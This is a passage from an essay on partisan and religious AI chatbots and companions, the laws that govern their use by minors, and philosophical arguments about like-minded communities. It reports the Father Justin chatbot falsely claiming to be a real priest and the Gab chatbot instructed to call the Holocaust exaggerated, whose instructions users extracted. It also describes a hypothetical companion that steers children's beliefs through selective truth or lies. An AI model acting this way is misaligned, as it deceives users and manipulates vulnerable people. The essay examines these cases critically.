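Religious chatbots vary in how closely they follow the teachings of the religion they represent. Magisterium AI answers questions from Catholic Church documents and cites them. In 2024, the American organisation Catholic Answers launched a chatbot called Father Justin, which told users that it was a real priest and that they could baptise a baby in the sports drink Gatorade. Within days, the organisation removed the chatbot's title and clerical collar.

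Political versions have had similar trouble. Truth Social, President Trump's social network, added an AI search tool in August 2025. The tool relied heavily on conservative news outlets, but reporters found that it still contradicted Trump on whether the 2020 election was stolen. In 2024, people extracted the instructions for the chatbot on Gab, a far-right network, and found that Gab had instructed it to consider the Holocaust exaggerated. That chatbot would be a good example of the worry about communities, except that few people outside Gab's small following had any reason to use it.

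Parents have more control over whether and how long a child uses AI than over the opinions the AI voices. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* describes separate rules for under-18s, a system that estimates a user's age, and parental controls. The concerns it discusses are flirtation, suicide and self-harm. China's rules give parents more, including summaries of a child's activity and the power to block particular characters, but not the power to change a character's opinions.

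Parents can get round this because objectivity is a default that an explicit instruction can override. A father could type "explain moral questions from an Orthodox Jewish point of view" into the settings of an account his daughter uses. But she could delete the instruction, and the chatbot might stop following it after a long conversation. Parents who want a more reliable method would need an app whose operator shares their beliefs. They would then be choosing a set of opinions, much as they do when they choose a religious school, and every family that chose the same app would get the same set.

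### How much sorting would it take?

Even if partisan chatbots were common, the worry would come true only if communities split fairly thoroughly between them. The averaging example shows how thorough the split would have to be. The two communities start with average opinions of 0.4 and 0.6, and the AI has the same generous weight as before. Suppose there are two chatbots, with opinions of 0.1 and 0.9, and each person uses one or the other.

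| Share of each community using the chatbot on its own side | Gap between communities | Spread within each |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.56 | 0.04 |

If 60% of each community uses its own side's chatbot, the communities end up slightly closer together than they were without AI, and neighbours disagree more because some of them use the other side's chatbot. The gap between the communities starts to widen at about 63%. Neighbours become more alike than they were without AI only at about 82%. The 82% figure is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that people's choice of chatbot is unrelated to their private views, when a community's dissenters would be the most likely to choose the other side's chatbot.

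The experiment in which people chose a chatbot to help check headlines gives a rough idea of how far partisans might sort themselves. The share of liberals who chose their own side's chatbot passed the 82% mark, but the share of conservatives who did so fell well short. However, participants were choosing between two chatbots with known politics for a single task. Someone choosing a companion also cares about its voice, its price and whether it can help with algebra.

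Chatbot use looks more concentrated than divided. In a Pew Research Center survey from late 2025, 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT, compared with 23% for Gemini and 9% for Character.AI. Party loyalty can't split teenagers very far when so many use the same product. Research that Karadal and Keküllüoğlu cite also found that people perceive a leftward slant in many models' answers but prefer the more neutral answers. That gives companies a commercial reason to keep answers near the political middle, although people may say they want neutrality and still enjoy a chatbot that agrees with them.

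### A few suppliers and many copies

For now, a few companies supply most chatbots, which makes it harder for communities to have their own. A chatbot that teaches a small church's doctrine also has to compete with ChatGPT at homework, recipes and everything else, and its users can switch to another app in seconds. If they can take their stored notes with them, as participants in the basic income experiment could, they don't have to start the friendship from scratch.

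This protection is weaker than it looks, because a community doesn't have to build its own model. It can rent one of the best and add instructions, and the church's chatbot will be about as good at algebra as any other. The developer can still refuse such a customer or cut it off, so the strength of this protection depends on how a few companies apply their policies.

They have no such control over open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone can download, run and retrain it. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, to answer questions that the original avoided, such as those about Tiananmen Square. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and collected some 40,000 prompts for the retraining. A group could use much the same method to add taboos.

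Retraining can be cheap too. In 2023, the researcher David Rozado spent less than $300 adjusting one of OpenAI's older models to give right-wing answers, and called the result RightWingGPT. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a small model does not necessarily argue badly. If a community runs a copy on its own computers, the developer cannot switch it off, and the community can keep its instructions private.

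The technology to give each community its own AI is already cheap. It is harder to persuade most members to use it every day and to stop them from using other AIs. Few communities outside strict religious groups and authoritarian states have that much control over their members. A retrained model on a church's own server may also fall behind general products within months, and teenagers who can use those products on their phones will notice the difference.

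### What the laws on minors cover

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is the best-known American law on AI companions. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. For users they know to be minors, they must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York's law, which took effect two months earlier, also requires a procedure for suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion isn't human.

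Neither law regulates the opinions an AI conveys. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value Embedding and Procedural Defence"), compares them with a draft of China's rules for AI companions. In Xin's reading, American lawmakers treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide what sort of relationship to have with it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China's draft treats users as vulnerable and requires designers to build in approved values.

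In *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, Duball describes China as only the latest jurisdiction to tackle harms from companions and chatbots. Australia's online safety codes have required companion services since March 2026 to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children. The European Union's AI Act comes a little closer to regulating opinion, because it bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. That ban might cover a hidden campaign to turn children against their parents, but it almost certainly would not cover a tutor that openly teaches a religion.

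Some proposals would keep minors away from companions altogether. China already bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors, and requires a guardian's consent before children under 14 use other companions. In October 2025, American senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The main advantage of such bans on this question is that they reduce an AI's influence on children's opinions without anyone having to decide which opinions are acceptable.

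Rules on AI companions can miss the product that matters most. China's companion rules exclude learning and education services, so they may not cover an AI tutor that a child talks to for six hours a day, though China's general rules on AI content still apply. In the United States, a law against AI tutors that teach only one side would probably conflict with the constitutional protection of speech and with parents' long-established right to choose a religious education.

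## What would be lost if each community agreed with itself?

Even where a government could forbid one-sided AI tutors, it isn't obvious that it should. The answer depends on what a community loses when its members stop disagreeing, and on who bears the loss.

In a hypothetical small town, everyone belongs to the same church. The town gives every child an AI companion that is kind, patient and truthful. It helps with algebra, explains why it rains, and presents the creed as what the church teaches, so it never has to say anything false. But it never raises doubts about the creed or mentions that other people have them. Nobody forbids anyone to leave. The children grow up happy and agree with each other about God, marriage and how to live.

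Many people will feel that something is wrong here, but it is hard to say what. Nobody has lied to the children or threatened them, and their parents are using better tools to do what parents have always done.

### Why a true belief might need opponents

The philosopher John Stuart Mill would have objected to a community's uniform opinion even if it were entirely true. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that people who never hear their opinion challenged hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They forget the reasons for it and often what it means. He complained that most Christians of his day revered the command to love their neighbour as themselves but took their actual standards from what their neighbours did. He thought the early Christians, who still had to win people over, had felt the meaning of their creed much more strongly.

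The town's companion may teach the reasons for the creed very well, but Mill thought that learning the reasons for an opinion was not always enough. He accepted that pupils can learn geometry without meeting anyone who denies it, because all the arguments are on one side. But in religion, morals and politics, he thought, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answering the case for its rivals. He thought pupils therefore had to hear rival opinions from people who believed them and would argue for them as hard as they could, not just from their own teachers with the refutation attached.

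Mill expected humanity to settle more and more questions, and he welcomed this where the settled answer was true, because he did not value disagreement for its own sake. He regretted only the loss of the practice people get from defending the answer, and wanted teachers to find a substitute that would press the difficulties on a pupil like "a dissentient champion, eager for his conversion". An AI could be very good at this, even though it wouldn't believe what it argued. Mill wanted real believers because they argue hardest, and AI now out-argues expert debaters. The town's companion could argue the unbeliever's side every week and be just as kind while doing so.

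Mill also observes in *On Liberty* that minority sects keep their doctrines more alive than established churches do, partly because outsiders keep questioning them. By his standard, a town where everyone agrees, within a divided country, is better off than a whole country where everyone agrees, provided outsiders' questions still reach the town. But he also thought that rival opinions usually each hold part of the truth, and that hearing them clash helps calm bystanders more than committed partisans. If every community were uniform, people would still voice both parts of the truth somewhere, but few bystanders would be left to put them together.

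Mill supported these claims with history and observation, not measurement. A woman who lives by her creed but can't defend it might also fairly answer that hearing the case for divorce every week wouldn't improve her marriage.

### How a group can give up too early

Some of a town's beliefs can be tested, such as how to treat back pain or teach children to read. On these questions, people can agree too soon. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) used computer simulations to show that a community of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results.

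In an invented example, an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%, but nobody knows this yet. Three doctors each try the new treatment on five patients, and a doctor gives it up if fewer than half recover. Each doctor has a 32% chance of giving up through bad luck. If the three work separately, the chance that they all give up is 0.32³, or about 3%, so somebody nearly always carries on and can discover that the new treatment is better. If they pool their fifteen patients and decide together, each doctor's chance of giving up falls from 32% to 21%, but if one gives up, they all do, and nobody is left to discover the mistake.

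A community that shares less also takes longer to reach an answer. Stafford, in *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)*, describes an experiment in which groups whose members could always see each other's solutions to a problem explored fewer possibilities. The best compromise seemed to be letting people see the others' solutions only every third round. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things that can help teams solve problems, even people's reluctance to change their habits, do so by keeping several solutions under consideration for longer.

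A town where everyone consults one companion is like the doctors who pool everything, but a country of separate towns is like the doctors who work apart. Zollman's result therefore also supports letting towns differ, since a country in which every town used the same AI might give up on good ideas sooner.

But the differences have to end eventually, or nobody benefits from what the successful towns learned. In a later paper, quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman found two ways to preserve a useful variety of views: limit what people hear from each other, or have them start with extreme beliefs. Either can help, but both together "make the diversity too stable", and the group never settles on the truth. Towns would have both if they heard little from outside and their residents' AI companions kept strengthening what the residents already believed.

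Other philosophers object that reducing contact is poor advice for real groups, because the benefit depends on the details of the model. The argument also assumes that people can test their beliefs against results, as a doctor does by counting recoveries, and the town has no such test for its beliefs about the Trinity.

### What enclaves are good for

A like-minded group also affects people outside it, who stop hearing its reasons. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, calls such groups enclaves and gives an example of how much one dissenter can matter. American appeals judges are supposed to accept a government agency's reading of the law if it is reasonable. Panels made up entirely of judges from the party likely to oppose the agency accepted its reading 33% of the time. Panels with a majority of such judges and one from the other party accepted it 62% of the time. The cases may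 have differed in other ways, but the judges were all trained lawyers applying a rule they knew.

Mixed groups have drawbacks too. People with high status speak first and have more influence, while those with low status often keep quiet. Sunstein suggests that feminism, the civil rights movement, religious conservatism and the movement for gay rights all needed enclaves where like-minded people could work out their views before facing everyone else. A society without enclaves might be calmer, but it would have fewer ideas. He warns most about total or nearly total isolation, so he wants enclaves to exist, but he also wants their members to meet people who disagree. He doesn't think they must hear every view, so a group discussing affirmative action doesn't need to hear a defense of slavery.

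The imaginary town does well on the first half of this advice, since a place to talk without embarrassment is valuable if people elsewhere laugh at the town's faith. The town does badly on the second half, and outsiders lose too, because they never learn why anyone would want to live as the townspeople do.

Some members of an enclave also have more power than others. A companion that teaches the elders' creed adds to the influence of people who already have plenty. A girl who reads the creed differently would need a smaller group within the enclave where she could discuss her view, and the companion doesn't provide one.

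### Does a free society need free communities?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would leave the town alone. In *The liberal archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) treats freedom of association as the fundamental principle of a free society. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains the metaphor in Kukathas's title, in which society is a sea and its associations are islands. The society is liberal because people can found islands and move between them, however strict the rules on any one island. Most liberals think the freedom to join and leave groups is necessary for a liberal society, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking it is enough.

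Kukathas's view is attractive in the case of AI because if the state could order the town's companion to raise doubts, officials would choose which ones. China's rules show that governments don't always make such choices to encourage open debate. Kukathas would also give minority groups no special privileges, so the town presumably couldn't ask taxpayers to pay for its companion.

Like him, Baccarini and Perhat want to protect freedom of conscience, but in *Living According to Conscience* they argue that the freedom to leave isn't enough to protect it. The town illustrates one reason it may not be. The children are free to leave, but people rarely seek another way of life if nobody has told them that one exists.

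In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the liberal philosopher John Rawls argued that people who reason freely and honestly will go on disagreeing about religion and how to live, because the evidence is complicated and their experiences differ. He called this reasonable pluralism, and thought that only state force could hold a whole society to one creed. But he accepted that churches could be as united as their members liked, because people who left a church kept all their rights as citizens.

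A country of towns that each agree on a different creed would formally count as plural by Rawls's standard. But his explanation of why people disagree should also apply within each town. If thousands of people in a town all give the same answer about God, either the doubters have moved away or something besides free reasoning has shaped their views. Rawls's society also depends on citizens who accept that reasonable people can reject their creed. Someone who has never met such a person may find that hard to believe, and may be less willing to share power with the next town.

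Rawls wanted schools only to teach children their rights as citizens, including that leaving their religion is not a crime, and to prepare them to support themselves and cooperate with others. Mill would have wanted children to examine their parents' faith too, but Rawls deliberately didn't require it. If the companion added a few honest lessons about the law and the wider society, Rawls would probably have had little reason to interfere.

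### Whose future is it?

The adults in the town chose its way of life, or at least chose to stay, but the children had no such choice. In 1980 the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that children have a "right to an open future". *The child's right to an open future* (Darby, 2013) explains that this right protects choices that children can't make yet but will be entitled to make as adults. For example, a toddler can't choose a religion, but her parents are supposed to protect her right to choose one later. They violate that right if they make sure she never can.

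The usual test case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). The Amish are Christian communities that live apart from modern society and mostly farm for a living. Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16, but three Amish fathers withdrew theirs at 14 or 15, after the eighth grade, and a county court fined each of them $5. The fathers argued that high school would endanger their children's salvation, and an expert on the Amish testified that compulsory attendance could eventually destroy their communities.

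The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. It found that one or two more years of school would do little for children who were already learning farm work at home, and that the Amish had supported themselves and obeyed the law for centuries. Anyone who wants to keep a child's future open also has to answer the majority's argument that if the state sends the child to high school to save her from her parents' influence, the state will largely determine her religious future instead. An AI that raised doubts about every creed would also influence her religious future.

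Justice White agreed with the result but found the case close. He wrote that some Amish children might want to become ballet dancers or nuclear physicists. He said the case would have been very different if the Amish had refused all schooling, and he accepted the exemption largely because the children had already had eight years of it. If the town's companion teaches its children at home from the age of two, it replaces those years of school.

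Justice Douglas dissented in part, writing that the decision put at risk "the future of the student, not the future of the parents". He wanted courts to hear from the children. Of these, only 15-year-old Frieda Yoder had testified, and she said she had left school because of her own religion. Douglas accepted the exemption for her father but not for the other two fathers.

His proposal treats children as people with views of their own, but it wouldn't help much in the town. A judge who asked the children there whether they were content would get answers shaped by thirteen years with the companion. The better the companion did its job, the more sincerely they would say yes. But upbringing also shaped the answers of Frieda Yoder, her parents and nearly everyone else who has inherited a religion, so that influence alone can't be enough to disqualify an answer.

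One problem with Feinberg's right to an open future is that nobody can keep every future open. A child raised in Chicago will find it as hard to become Amish as an Amish child will find it to become a physicist. The wider society offers more options, but not everything the Amish have. The right makes more sense as a minimum, which lets parents favour one future as long as they don't make the others unreachable.

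American judges still rely on *Yoder*. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for religious parents in Maryland who wanted to take their children out of lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court didn't say that merely exposing children to contrary ideas is unconstitutional. Even so, if a state school required every pupil to talk to an AI companion with moral opinions, religious parents could probably demand an exemption.

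Secular communities may have less protection. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Dunman on Mahmoud v. Taylor’s Unanswered Questions* (2026), the Court based the parents' right on the free exercise of religion, and *Yoder* had already excluded ways of life that rest on philosophy alone. Religious parents don't always win, though. *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (Totenberg and Hopz, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the Court turned down a Maine father who wanted his son exempted from required vaccines.

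### Changing the town one feature at a time

Suppose first that the companion lies to the children, telling them that no scientist thinks the Earth is old and that people outside the town are miserable. Everything else stays the same. Feinberg's objection becomes very strong, because a choice based on false information about the alternatives is barely a choice. Mill's also becomes stronger, since the children would be defending their creed against opponents who don't exist. In the doctors' case, the equivalent is a doctor inventing results, which does more damage than keeping real ones private.

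Kukathas would find it harder to object, because nobody is stopping anyone from leaving, and people in strict communities have always told their children frightening stories about the world outside. But a child who believes that there is nothing outside the community is no freer to leave than one who is locked in. A defender of Kukathas would have to say that deceiving people about what is outside counts as stopping them from leaving, and then decide how much exaggeration to allow.

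In another case, the companion is truthful again, but anyone who leaves the church loses their job, their house, their family's company and a companion that has known them since they were two. Mill and Zollman would see dissenters falling silent, and the town would look even more united than it is. The difficulty for Kukathas is that every part of this is an exercise of freedom, since nobody has a duty to employ a former member or invite one to dinner. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a town in which a white association shuns one family, and then any white neighbour who refuses to join in. Everyone is using a right that liberals accept, but some people still have no real way to leave.

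Some people leave even when leaving is hard. In *Yoder*, Douglas cited a Pennsylvania Amish church that had lost 30% of its members, and reports of losses of up to 50% elsewhere. Those who left mostly had only an eighth-grade education and a large family that disapproved. Outsiders can make leaving easier without changing what the companion teaches. They can offer those who leave housing, a way to finish school, and the right to take their companion's stored notes to another service. Believers in freedom of association ought to accept this, and it would help more than an order to teach both sides.

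The last variation is the most likely in practice. The companion is truthful and leaving is easy, but a six-year-old girl asks directly whether everybody believes in God.

If the companion says "No, many people don't, and your parents can tell you why they do", most of the objections become weaker. She now knows that there is something else to believe, which is most of what Feinberg and Rawls require, and her parents still get the first chance to answer. Mill would still be dissatisfied, since one sentence is no substitute for hearing from an opponent, but he would consider it a start. If the companion changes the subject every time, it hasn't lied, but she will learn that people don't ask this question. Mill thought that fear of heresy does the most harm to people who never become heretics, because they stop following their own thoughts, afraid of where they might lead.

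Requiring companions to answer a child's sincere questions truthfully therefore seems better than requiring them to raise doubts. That way, no official has to decide which doubts a six-year-old should hear, because she decides by asking. This doesn't help a child who never thinks to ask, but six-year-olds ask about most things.

### Which damage can outside voices repair?

If the town's children meet unbelievers when they grow up, that may make up for what the companion left out. Nguyen argues in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* that this depends on whether they have learned to distrust outsiders, as people in an echo chamber do, or just haven't heard from them, as in an "epistemic bubble". Friends and neighbourhoods can create such a bubble without any software.

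The original town is a bubble. Its children don't know what unbelievers think, but they have no reason to assume that unbelievers are wicked or dishonest. A cousin's visit, a library book or an evening with an ordinary chatbot could teach them a lot about other views. The children may also be surer of their creed than they should be, because everyone around them agrees. Nguyen borrows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of someone who checks a newspaper story by buying more copies of the same newspaper. Similarly, forty classmates who all learned the creed from the same companion are not forty independent sources, but a child who understands this can correct for it.

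The companion could turn the bubble into an echo chamber without lying. It would only have to mention every real fraud and cruelty that outsiders commit and none of their kindness. It could also warn the children, accurately, that people outside will call them brainwashed. When somebody does, the children will trust the companion more because it was right. Contact with outsiders can then make things worse. Some readers of Shlegeris's essay hoped that an honest chatbot would win people over, but these children would have learned not to believe it.

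Nguyen thinks someone who grows up like this may be blameless. A teenager can read widely, check sources and think hard, and still reject every good source because of what she learned first about whom to trust. If she had encountered the same evidence in a different order, she might have rejected the town's beliefs instead. To escape, she would have to set aside nearly everything she believes and reconsider all sources from scratch. Few people could do that, and she has no obvious reason to try.

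Derek Black grew up in a neo-Nazi family and was a star of white nationalist radio as a teenager. At college, almost everyone shunned him, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, invited him to Shabbat dinners and was always kind to him. Black slowly came to trust Stevenson, then spent years rethinking his worldview, and now speaks publicly against the movement. He had presumably heard the arguments against Nazism many times before, but now he had an outsider he trusted.
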